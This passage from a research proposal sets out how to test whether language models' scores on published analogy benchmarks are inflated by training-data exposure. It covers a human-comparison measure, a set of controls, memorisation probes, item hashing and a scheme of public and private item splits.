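People would answer both the published and the new items, with each person seeing some of each. The main measure would be:

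advantage on published items = (model's published score − model's new score) − (people's published score − people's new score)

If a model scored 95% on published items and 85% on new ones, while people scored 82% and 80%, the published items would give the model an eight-point advantage, because its score drops ten points on the new items and people's drops two. Researchers should exclude people who recognise the published tests. They should also compare which wrong answers models and people give and how difficulty affects each, as *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends for digit matrices.

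People and models would then take the same controls:

| Control | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Show the options in both orders | A preference for the first or second option |
| Remove the first pair | Answers that depend on word association |
| Change the first pair so that the other option is right | A stored answer, or failure to use the relation |
| Write the problem as a sentence instead of using colons | Dependence on the usual format |
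| Add an unrelated pair | Distraction by irrelevant words |

Each model should answer every item several times, with web search switched off and no mention of the original studies. The researchers should fix the prompts and scoring rules in advance and record each model's version and reasoning setting. Running the test with and without code would help separate analogy from other demands such as counting.

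Memory probes would come after the scored test, so that they couldn't affect the answers. One option is to hide some of an item's words and ask the model to restore them. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) used this method on three published analogy datasets. The best model restored the exact text in 14% of cases when it could see 80% of the words. The paper concluded that memorisation was not a problem, but without comparable unseen text, it is hard to tell whether 14% is high or low. In the new study, the success rate on new items would show how often a model can guess the hidden words. The rate on passages certain to be in its training data would show how often the probe detects real memories.

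The researchers should run open models on their own computers. For other models, they should use accounts whose terms forbid training on inputs. Before testing, they could publish a cryptographic hash of all 600 items, a short code that would expose any later change without revealing the items. They could include a few unscored sample items in the report of the first test.

After the first round, the researchers would publish the 400 tested items with their answers and keep the other 200 private. Because the items were divided at random, later models should do equally well on both groups unless publication made a difference. If a new model did much better on the published items, the researchers could attribute the gap to exposure without access to the model's training data. They should test each later model on the private items only once, and replace those items if they leaked.
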